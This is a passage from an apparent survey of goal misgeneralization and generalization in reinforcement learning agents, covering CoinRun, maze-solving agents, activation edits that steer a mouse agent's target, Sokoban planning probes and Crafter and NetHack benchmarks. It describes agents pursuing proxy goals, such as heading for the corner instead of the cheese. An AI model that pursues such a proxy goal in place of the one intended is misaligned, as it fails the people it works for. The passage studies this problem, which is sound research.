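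They didn't test proxy goals, so it isn't clear that their estimate would solve the problem in Keys and Chests. To avoid wasting time on impossible levels, the program gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This could discard the mazes needed to teach the intended goal, because a mouse that always runs to the corner might never reach the cheese in a distinguishing maze.

*SPADE* (2026) applies regret-based selection to language-model agents but estimates regret as the agent's return with a hint minus its return without one. This avoids waiting for the agent to succeed by chance, though a hint can mislead the agent, and with smaller models the estimate was sometimes negative.

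### Asking an expert

All of these methods rely on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state: the training system can produce distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct in them. The second is easy to overlook. If a programmer had implemented CoinRun's reward as ten points for touching the end wall, the reward would look right in every ordinary level, but training on levels with a moved coin would only reinforce the wrong goal.

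If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the agent could instead ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

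Under five of the rules, the agent asked for help when it was unsure about its next action, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. All five led to more coins than no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags those that differ. The detector did better than the first five rules when applied to the agent's internal representation. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as one that used the detector, and significantly better than those that asked when unsure.

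Letting an expert make some of the moves raises the score no matter when the expert takes over, so a higher score with help than without it is weak evidence that an agent recognizes unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking for help at random worked well because it brought in the expert early in the level.

To find out how much better the timing of requests for help could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, directly on levels with moved coins. Both did much better than every other rule, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the first agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the representation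 doesn't capture the coin. This is reasonable, but they examined only one late layer, and a policy may fail to use information that the representation contains.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the result about random asking. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games, and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, with a well-chosen frequency, was among the strongest methods. Policies trained directly on the test levels still did far better in many environments. In 15 of the 19, these policies did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's internal signals.

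These experiments don't all concern wrong goals, however. In CoinRun, the test levels differed from the training levels in difficulty, so an agent mainly needed help with its skills. In addition, the experts were trained networks or programmed controllers that always answered for a fixed penalty, which we can't expect of a person.

### Learning several candidate goals

Because the training rewards fit more than one goal, another approach is to learn several reward functions that all agree with the training data but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled situations. In CoinRun, a function that rewards touching the coin and one that rewards being at the end of the level give different rewards once the coin has moved, and the designer can then be asked which one they meant.

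Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm, ACE, takes a similar approach and has a person choose between two such candidate rewards. They also tested a "prudent" version that trained on the average of the two rewards, without any human choice. It collected 65.42% of the coins, which is about half of ACE's improvement over the standard agent.

ACE doesn't need correct rewards in distinguishing levels, but it still needs the levels, which it used to form the two candidates and to retrain the agent. An agent that first encounters a moved coin after training has ended would get no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the algorithm in only one game, where two candidates were enough and one of them was right. In a game with many possible proxies, the intended goal might not be among the candidates, and then neither having a person choose one nor averaging them could recover it.

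## What do probes and interventions find inside these agents?

Trinh and colleagues had only indirect evidence that a CoinRun agent's representation doesn't capture the coin. Researchers can examine a representation more directly with probes, or with interventions that change the network's activity to see whether the agent plays differently.

Probes and interventions can give different results. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for the direction of the exit and one for the level number. If the actor uses only the exit direction, a probe can still decode the level number perfectly, but changing it has no effect on play. Interventions can also mislead if they push the layer's activity to values that never occur in normal play, because the agent may then change course for reasons unrelated to how it usually chooses its actions.

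### Why a critic benefits from recognizing the level

In the Procgen game Ninja, the goal is always to the right and the agent sees only part of the level. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels that begin with the same arrangement of objects on different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Moving right is the best first action in both, so the actor can treat the two screens alike. But with a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount of 0.1% per step, the correct values are about 9.76 and 9.51. To predict them from the first screen, the critic has to identify the level, for example by its background.

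In a standard PPO agent, the actor and critic share an encoder, so features the critic uses also reach the actor, which may come to rely on them. When Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 to 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels scored better at test time but had less accurate critics. In one Ninja level, the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line over the episode, much as Hilton and colleagues saw in a CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels. These results are consistent with the actor relying on the critic's features but don't establish it, because extra levels make values harder to memorize and also help the actor in other ways.

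A better test is to give the actor and critic separate networks. Earlier attempts had often failed because the actor's training signal is too sparse and noisy to train an encoder well. Raileanu and Fergus also trained the actor's network to predict advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual play. Wasting one step lowers the expected return by about 0.01 in both Ninja levels, so training the network to predict advantages does much less to make it distinguish the levels.

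This method, called DAAC, averaged 131 on the 200 training levels and 162 on held-out levels across the sixteen games, with PPO's score set to 100. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), a rival method, averaged 145 and 152. DAAC therefore did worse than PPG on the training levels but better on new ones, as expected if its actor relied less on level-specific features. The full method, IDAAC, also discourages features that reveal which of two screens came first in an episode. It scored 164 on held-out levels, too close to DAAC's 162 to count as an improvement, since scores varied by about 6 between runs.

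Two variants of DAAC did worse than the original on held-out levels in four games. One kept separate networks but trained the actor's network to predict values instead of advantages. The other used a shared network to predict both values and advantages. In these games, neither separate networks nor advantage prediction alone was enough to match DAAC.

### Measuring level information

Scores alone can't show whether separation removes information about the level. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this information in agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They used mutual information, which for a representation Z and a level L is

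I(Z; L) = Σ p(z, ℓ) ln [p(z, ℓ) / (p(z) p(ℓ))],

with an integral in place of the sum over z when the activity is continuous. It is zero if the activity is independent of the level. If 200 levels are equally common and the activity always identifies the right one, it is ln 200, or about 5.3. The researchers estimated it from 4,096 time steps per agent, using the distances between neighbouring points.

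The table shows how PPO's representations changed when the actor and critic had separate encoders, compared with a shared encoder.

| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level it is | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are successive | −96% | +324% |

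Garcin and colleagues explain this division with an imaginary inspector on an assembly line who accepts or rejects each part. The actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic must also track how many parts are left, which differs between levels. If some levels have more defective parts than others, the "reject" state is more common in those levels, so even an ideal actor carries some information about the level, which is unavoidable and harmless.

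The actor's information about returns increased even though nothing trained its separate encoder to predict them, probably because the agent saw different screens. The critic's estimates influence where the agent goes by determining which actions PPO reinforces. The new screens contained more information about returns, and the actor's encoder kept 90% of it, compared with 89% for the shared encoder. The share of level information changed more. A shared encoder kept 65% of what the screens contained about the level, while a separate actor's encoder kept 52% and a separate critic's encoder kept 88%.

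Separated PPO scored higher than shared PPO on both training and held-out levels, and it outperformed even a shared network with four times as many parameters. But the two setups also differed in how many times they trained on each batch of experience. According to the published settings, the shared network made three passes, the separate actor one, and the separate critic nine. Fewer passes give an actor less opportunity to memorize, which may explain part of the drop in level information. Adding advantage prediction to the separate actor made no noticeable difference to its scores, which casts some doubt on how much that component contributed to DAAC.

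PPG is a more serious complication. After every 32 rounds of ordinary updates, it trains the actor's encoder to predict values using the data from all those rounds. With separate encoders, PPG's actor kept 75% of the available level information, far more than PPO's actor and more than the 70% kept by the version of PPG with a shared encoder. Yet PPG generalizes better than standard PPO. An actor can evidently contain a lot of level information and still play well on new levels, perhaps because it makes little use of that information.

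Garcin and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what else the encoder learns. They split the information about a value V into two parts:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V)].

The first kind of information helps predict values within any level, while the second is specific to particular levels. Enlarging the pool of data that PPG used to predict values increased both returns and the actor's information about values. The extra level-specific information came mainly from the additional updates. The paper concludes that the actor learns the first kind of information from large, varied batches, and that this benefit outweighs the harm from the second.

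They also prove an upper bound on the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / n),

where n is the number of training levels, Z is the actor's representation and no value exceeds D/2 in size. For a game with returns from 0 to 10, D is 20. With 200 levels and an actor's representation that always identifies the level, the gap can be at most 4.6 points. Halving the information lowers the limit only to 3.3. The bound explains why level information is a risk, but it is too loose to predict the gap of a particular agent. To find out whether an actor uses its level information, researchers could remove it from a trained network and see how play on familiar and new levels changes.

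### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made this kind of edit for goals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of cells in the top-right corner. The researchers tested the agent on about 5,200 mazes with the cheese outside that block and a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it had learned something about cheese as well as about the corner.

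The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. The researchers looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found eleven channels whose positive values followed it. To test whether the agent used these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a second maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

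The channels therefore influence behaviour largely through the cheese's position, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else. The result was less striking when measured as the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes. Copying the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% if the cheese positions differed and by 0.88% if they matched. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the selected channels had the expected larger effect when the positions differed, but most of their effect remained when the positions matched.

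### Subtracting and moving the cheese

The team also made the agent ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. Subtracting the same layer's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese gave them a "cheese vector", which they then subtracted from that layer's activity at every step of the episode. At the starting square, this must reproduce the activity of a maze without cheese, but it isn't guaranteed to work once the mouse has moved.

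In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an earlier post by the team, reports that adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so disturbing the network isn't enough to produce the effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two cells of its original position. The simplest explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the agent, much as the edits by Hilton and colleagues partly blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. This would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the agent could already see the cheese. However, in a few mazes the edited agent behaved differently from an agent in a maze with no cheese.

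To attract the mouse to a chosen place, the researchers set a single activation in one of the eleven channels, number 55, to 5.5 at the matching position. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target:

(π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t).

In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the mouse's per-step probability of following the path to a target averaged 0.647 over all possible targets when channel 55 was edited, and 0.695 when all eleven channels were edited. These are probabilities for each step, not rates of reaching the target. A mouse that takes the right step with probability 0.7 each time completes a ten-step path without a detour only about 3% of the time.

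The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top right corner and became less reliable farther from that route. Placing real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did, so the network must also detect cheese through something other than the eleven channels.

Whether the team changed the agent's goal depends partly on how "goal" is defined. A reader of the post suggested that channel 55 represents the agent's belief about where the cheese is, not a motivation to get it. One of the researchers replied that changing this belief is part of changing what the agent seeks. The experiments support the reader's description at least as well, because they show how to change the target's apparent position but don't locate what makes the agent choose between the cheese and the corner.

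### A signal that stops meaning "cheese"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) looked for that choice in the last convolutional layer of the same network. Several of its channels seemed to indicate the direction of the cheese. When channel 73 was strongly active at a fork, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, both when the cheese was in its usual block and when it was elsewhere. At these forks, the cheese was to the right in 98% of mazes when it was in its usual block, but in only 33% when it was elsewhere. In the other 67%, the route to the corner was to the right.

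A probe trained on ordinary mazes would probably have led researchers to label this channel "the cheese is to the right", and tests on new seeds from the same generator would have supported that label. Only mazes with the cheese in unfamiliar places show that the channel represents something closer to "go right". As with proxy goals, testing on new seeds can't distinguish between two quantities that always vary together in the generator's levels.

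An intervention on a similar channel, number 121, showed that the agent uses these signals. This channel pushes the mouse upwards, usually away from the cheese when it is at the bottom right. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese there, setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. The edit helped in 16% of mazes and hurt in 4%. The mouse still missed the cheese in almost half the mazes, so the pull towards the corner must involve many other parts of the network.

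### Several targets in the same channels

An agent with more than one target may not have a separate channel for each. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained on an unlimited supply of Heist levels. In these levels, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. Unlike Keshari's Heist agents, it mastered the game. The same channels responded to all four objects, and how strongly they activated depended on which object was the target.

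In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. The thesis suggests that strongly negative activity marks places the agent still has to visit and fades as it collects the objects there, so raising all the values may imitate a later stage of the game. Setting the activity to zero in three arms of the maze sent the agent into the fourth arm every time. This second edit is better evidence because zero is within the normal range of these activations. Many of the thesis's other edits worked only with values that almost never occur in normal play.

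The same work shows that a failed probe can also mislead, because a network can evidently use information that a linear probe fails to find at a particular layer. Linear probes identified the current target with 99% accuracy from the third convolutional layer and the direction to move with 67% accuracy from a later layer. In the last layer examined, both accuracies fell to about chance, although the agent was still choosing good moves.

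It is unclear why this agent shares channels between targets while the cheese agent had channels devoted to cheese. The number of targets may explain the difference, but the two networks also differ in depth and in the levels they trained on.

### Plans in Sokoban

An agent's plans are harder to detect than its representations of what is on the screen now, such as cheese or keys, because whether a probe's prediction is correct depends on what the agent does later. Sokoban is a good game for looking for plans because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

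*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 puzzles with four boxes and four targets. The agent is a DRC network, with three recurrent convolutional layers that it updates three times before each move. It behaves as if it plans, although nobody programmed it to simulate future moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that showing such a network the first screen ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

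The researchers asked two questions about every square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will it next push a box off it? Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". A linear probe received the 32 activations g at the matching position in one layer and computed a score for each answer k,

score_k = w_k · g,

then chose the highest. The probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, which leaves it little room to work out a plan by itself. As a comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the puzzle's squares instead of the network's activity. They scored both with a measure that gives all five answers equal weight, since a probe could otherwise do well by always answering "never". The probes on the network's activity did far better. Giving them the eight neighbouring positions as well helped little, so the network stores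 most of this information at the square it concerns.

The probes learned from 3,000 episodes on training puzzles and were tested on 1,000 episodes on validation puzzles, which neither the probes nor the agent had seen. On a new puzzle, the agent has to work out a route from the layout. If it had recognized the puzzle, it could have recalled a memorized route, and the probes would have detected that memory. Accurate predictions on new puzzles still don't show that the agent uses the predicted information to choose its moves.

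Bush and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's own vectors to the activity:

g′ = g + w_k.

They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table compares the percentage of successes over 200 puzzles with the percentage for random vectors of similar size.

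| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors redirected the agent surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent less likely to take it. Their success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation above 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The third-layer edit to the box's route is the most convincing, since random vectors almost never worked there. The 200 puzzles of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

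These edits show that the agent uses the information, but a stored route could come from a fixed habit as well as from planning. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it also evaluates its options. In their examples, the decoded routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes change when a route turns out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves steadily improved. The agent began to solve extra puzzles when given more time at about the same stage of training as its routes became clearly decodable. Many abilities improve together during training, so this timing is weaker evidence than the edits.

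The evidence that this agent plans is therefore good, though the evidence that it evaluates routes comes mainly from selected examples. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a version of the agent that updates only once per move, in a network without recurrent layers, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. DRC's grid of activations matches the Sokoban board square by square, so the network can easily store a route and researchers can easily find it.

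## What does Crafter show about learning in an open-ended world?

Unlike a Sokoban agent, which sees its whole board and always has the same kind of task, a Crafter agent sees only the 9 × 7 cells around it and has 22 achievements to unlock, many of which require others first. To collect a diamond, for example, it needs an iron pickaxe. Making one requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. The furnace requires stone, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one. The agent has to find these materials in different places each time because the generator draws new terrain from smooth random noise, which produces connected lakes and mountains.

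### How the score weights rare achievements

Hafner gave each agent a budget of one million time steps and measured how often it unlocked each achievement during training. If sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i at least once, its score is

S = exp[(1/22) · Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

Crafter's score is a geometric mean of the success rates, except that the formula adds 1 to each rate before averaging and subtracts 1 from the result so that a single rate of zero doesn't make the whole score zero.

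If an agent with a score of 10% begins to collect diamonds in 1% of episodes, having never done so before, its score rises to 10.35%. If it instead collects wood in 95% of episodes, up from 90%, its score rises only to 10.03%. The average return rises more for the wood, by 0.05 compared with 0.01 for the diamonds. The two measures can differ widely even for a very good agent. An agent that always unlocked 20 achievements and never the other two would earn 91% of the maximum return, ignoring health, but score only 65%.

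### Scores since 2021

In the original experiments, PPO scored 4.6% and DreamerV2 scored 10.0%. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game, and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Five human experts, who had instructions and several hours of practice, scored 50.5% over 100 games.

PPO's low score was due in good part to its settings. Stanić, Tang and colleagues more than doubled the score to 10.3% by tuning those settings while keeping the same network (*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, 2022). Moon, Yeom and colleagues reached 15.6% by using a larger network and adding normalization (*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, 2023). That put plain PPO slightly ahead of DreamerV3, a newer world-model agent with 50 times as many parameters.

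At the same budget, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 27.9% in Craftax-Classic, a fast near-copy of Crafter. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports 58.1% after ten million steps for a world-model agent called EMERALD, and no other study discussed here reports a higher score.

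| Agent | Steps | Score (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 million | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| PPO, 2021 | 1 million | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| DreamerV2 | 1 million | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO, 2023 | 1 million | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| PPO with achievement distillation, 2023 | 1 million | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| Transformer world model, 2025 (Craftax-Classic) | 1 million | 27.9 | 14.8 |
| DreamerV3, largest version | 10 million | 39.6 | 15.4 |
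| Δ-IRIS | 10 million | 42.5 | 16.1 |
| EMERALD | 10 million | 58.1 | 16.8 |
| Human experts | – | 50.5 | 14.3 |

The scores for the two budgets can't be compared directly. The success rates at one million steps cover every training episode, including early ones in which the agent performs poorly, while EMERALD's come from 256 test episodes after training.

EMERALD's lead over Δ-IRIS comes almost entirely from two achievements. Δ-IRIS never made an iron pickaxe and made an iron sword in 1.6% of episodes, while EMERALD made each in about 42%. Putting EMERALD's two rates into Δ-IRIS's results would raise Δ-IRIS's score from 42.5% to 57.6%. EMERALD also beats the human experts overall, but it does worse than them on the hardest achievements. It collected a diamond in 0.5% of episodes and ate a home-grown plant in 0.1%, compared with 12% and 8% for the humans.

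### Many worlds with the same rules

Crafter's standard protocol can't show how many worlds an agent needs to train on to generalize. If episodes last 200 steps, an agent plays about 5,000 worlds in a million steps. Each one is new, so the training score is close to a score on unseen worlds. The protocol doesn't include agents trained on only 100 or 1,000 worlds for comparison, as CoinRun did. The number of worlds also varies between agents, because one that survives three times as long plays a third as many in the same number of steps. All the worlds have the same textures, rules and prerequisites.

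*Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) separates familiar worlds from new ones, though its agents are language models. A model practised in fixed training worlds for ten rounds and also played one new world per round. It averaged 8.4 achievements in the new worlds, compared with 7.2 for a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The practice evidently carried over to new worlds, but the experiment doesn't show whether more training worlds would have helped.

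Stanić and colleagues added variety that new seeds can't provide by drawing the most common objects, such as trees, cows and zombies, in four colour variants. In training, most of these objects had the original look and a small share had each of the other three. The original look never appeared in the test. The table gives scores after one million training steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Agent | Training score, original look only | Test score, 0% of each new look in training | 1% of each | 4% of each | 16% of each |
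|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 10.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Convolutional, full resolution | 11.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Recurrent | 10.7 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Recurrent, full resolution | 11.9 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Object-centric, self-attention | 11.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Object-centric, cross-attention | 10.7 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

The object-centric agents divide the image into patches and learn how much weight to give each one. When training included none of the new looks, the six agents lost between 28% and 46% of their scores. They still did far better than random play, probably because some things, such as water, looked the same. The object-centric agents' lead in that column, 8.0 to 7.7, is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 1. When each new look made up 16% of appearances in training, the drop disappeared.

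Even at 1%, each new look would appear on about two of the roughly 189 trees in a normal world, so the percentages can't be compared with the shares of distinguishing levels in the maze experiments, where most levels contained no misplaced cheese. The plain convolutional agent's results at 0% and 1% are identical, including the standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error.

A second set of variants changed the number of objects. The easiest worlds had 764 trees and 3 zombies, and the hardest had 52 trees and 60 zombies. Agents trained in the easiest worlds scored 15% to 18% there but 3% to 5% in the hardest. Part of this drop reflects the difficulty of the hardest worlds, but no agent trained in them, so the size of that part is unknown.

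Tests in normal worlds do allow such a comparison. The plain convolutional agent scored 8.8% in these tests after training in the easiest worlds and 10.3% after training in normal ones. But the self-attention agent scored higher after training in the easiest worlds, at 12.8% compared with about 11%. Plentiful resources may have let it practise later achievements it would otherwise have rarely reached, much as the easy levels in Procgen may work as a curriculum.

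### Does the network contain the next achievement?

Moon and colleagues recorded episodes played by an expert policy and trained a linear probe on a PPO agent's representation of each screen. The probe predicted which of the 22 achievements the expert would unlock next. It was right 44.9% of the time, although the median probability it assigned to the correct achievement was only 0.24.

This is well above the 4.5% expected from uniform guessing, but the screen also displays the inventory. A player with a wooden pickaxe and no stone will probably mine stone next, so a probe given only the inventory might also do quite well. The agents do rely on this display. When Stanić and colleagues removed it, their convolutional agent's score fell from 10.3% to 6.9%, and their recurrent agent's fell from 10.4% to 7.7%. The probe also predicts what the expert did, which may differ from what the PPO agent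 would do.

Moon and colleagues then trained the network to represent the next achievement more clearly, a method they call achievement distillation. Let ν be the change in the encoder's output when the agent unlocks an achievement, and let ψ represent a situation and action shortly before it. Let ψ′ represent another, randomly chosen moment in the same episode. With all three scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss is

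L = −ln [exp(ψ·ν/λ) / (exp(ψ·ν/λ) + exp(ψ′·ν/λ))],

where λ controls how sharply the loss separates the two moments. Reducing L makes ψ more similar to the achievement that follows it and ψ′ less similar. A second loss matches achievements between episodes, so that "collect iron" has a similar representation in every world. The method needs no labels, because a reward marks the moment when the agent unlocks something.

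The probe's accuracy rose to 73.6% and its median confidence to 0.75. This was expected, because the loss trains the network on nearly the same thing that the probe measures. The effect on play is more informative. The first loss raised the score from 15.6% to 19.0%, adding the second raised it to 20.4%, and also giving the policy the representation of its latest achievement as a memory raised it to 21.8%. Scores varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so the first increase is the best supported. Researchers would need an intervention like the edited routes in Sokoban to show that the agent uses this representation to choose what to do next.

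Dedieu and colleagues exclude the method from their comparison because, they say, it uses outside knowledge of Crafter's achievement hierarchy. This is only partly fair, since the method assumes that the hierarchy is the same in every world but isn't given the hierarchy itself.

### What world models get wrong

Burchi and Timofte compared real screens with DreamerV3's reconstructions and found that those with the largest errors were missing diamonds and skeletons' arrows. DreamerV3 compresses the screen into a single list of variables, whereas EMERALD uses a 4 × 4 grid of them, which preserves more information about where things are. Replacing EMERALD's grid with a single list, and using the simpler prediction method that goes with it, lowered its score from 58.1% to 31.8% and more than tripled its reconstruction error. But accurate reconstruction isn't enough for a high score, since a version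 of DreamerV3 with the grid had about the same reconstruction error as EMERALD and scored only 40.4%. EMERALD's transformer, which can draw on a longer history, probably accounts for much of the difference.

Dedieu and colleagues tested how well episodes imagined by their world models matched the game. They trained a classifier to identify 145 facts about the game, such as what each cell contains, from real screens, where it was 99% accurate. They then applied it to screens imagined up to 20 steps ahead. Accuracy fell with every step for all three models. A mismatch can come from chance rather than error, as when a zombie appears in one episode but not in another, so the researchers also inspected the images. In those from the weakest model, the player sometimes planted a sapling it didn't have. The best model rarely broke the game's rules, but it could still get the map wrong when the player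 returned to a place.

The best model depends on Crafter's lack of visual variety. It cuts the screen into 7 × 7 pixel patches, the size of a cell, and stores each new-looking patch as a code. The agent's score fell from 27.9% to 18.3% with 5 × 5 patches and to 10.1% with 9 × 9 patches. In a game with more varied artwork, the list of codes could become very long.

### A billion steps in under an hour

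In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run on the same graphics processor as the training. A PPO run of a billion steps takes 51 minutes in this version, called Craftax-Classic, and would take about a week at the original's best speed. The fast runs give the agent symbols for each cell instead of an image, so the agent doesn't have to learn to interpret images.

Some conclusions drawn from training runs of one million steps later proved wrong. PPO looked very weak in 2021, but with memory and a billion training steps it earned about 90% of the maximum return. Collecting a diamond and eating a plant are still the hardest achievements, however. According to *SCALAR* (2026), most of its comparison agents collect a diamond in only 35% to 40% of Craftax-Classic episodes.

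Matthews and colleagues also built Craftax, a harder game with nine floors and 65 achievements. All the methods they tested performed about equally after a million steps, but PPO with memory was clearly ahead after a billion. None of three exploration bonuses helped, and one significantly lowered the return. In Crafter, better exploration had nearly tripled the score of the agent that Jiang and colleagues tested at a far smaller budget, but the two results don't directly contradict each other because both the games and the budgets differ. Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax gives rewards often enough for agents to learn without a bonus. Exploration methods matter more when there is no task reward. In that setting, the method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) unlocked more achievements in Craftax-Classic than the same three bonuses did.

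Choosing levels by estimated regret helped less in Craftax than in the gridworld mazes. The version of PLR that trains only on stored levels barely beat random sampling, and ACCEL did no better. Nearly all Craftax worlds are solvable and the test worlds came from the ordinary generator, so random sampling was already a good choice. In worlds produced by one version of ACCEL, the agent collected diamonds more than 30% of the time, compared with 7% in ordinary worlds. This suggests its edits mostly made the game easier.

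Longer training has limits too. In full Craftax, training for ten billion steps gave hardly better results than training for one billion. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent earned 18% of the maximum reward, and *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no trained agent was known to have got beyond the first four floors. Even in Craftax-Classic, agents struggle with some goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) trained an agent there to reach many different goals. After a billion steps, it made a stone pickaxe on request 91% of the time but almost never an iron one.

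### What the critic values, and why agents enter lava

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used the fast version to study a PPO agent trained for ten billion steps. They edited game states and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. A diamond is valuable only to a player with an iron pickaxe, so the estimate should be highest when both are present. The critic passed this test in 95.6% of the states tested, while an arbitrary critic would pass about a quarter of the time. It passed the equivalent test for iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.7% of states.

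Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun critic ignored the coin, but a Crafter player can come across a diamond with or without the right pickaxe, so training was more likely to teach this critic to tell the cases apart. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, but it could have passed their tests by learning which combinations lead to reward, without representing how the game changes from step to step. The results also come from a single trained agent.

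That agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. The reward explains this behavior, which might look like a sign of a wrong goal. Each achievement is rewarded only once per episode, so there is little left to gain late in a game. Just before entering the lava, the agent was almost always low on food, water or energy. Starvation would have reduced its reward by 0.1 for each health point lost, while lava ended the episode without a penalty. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava, collected more diamonds and ate more plants.

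None of these Crafter studies is a controlled test of goal misgeneralization. The changed colours and object counts lowered scores, but an agent could score lower either because it lost its skills or because it competently pursued something else. Crafter's ores are always in the mountains, so an experimenter could test for misgeneralization by putting iron in open grassland, in full view of an agent with a stone pickaxe, and seeing whether the agent mines the iron or walks past it to the nearest mountain.

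## What does NetHack show that smaller games cannot?

Winning NetHack can easily take hundreds of thousands of turns, according to Küttler and colleagues, while collecting a diamond in Crafter takes a handful of tools and materials. An agent that dies early in NetHack never reaches most of the game, so its skill limits how much of the generator's variety it trains on, even if more seeds are added.

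### Training on a restricted set of dungeons

Küttler and colleagues' baseline agent receives the map as a grid in which each cell holds one of 5,991 numbers, each standing for a kind of monster, object or dungeon feature. The network learns a short list of values for each number and runs convolutional layers over the whole map and over the 9 × 9 cells around the character. It then combines the outputs with the character's statistics and passes the result to a recurrent layer.

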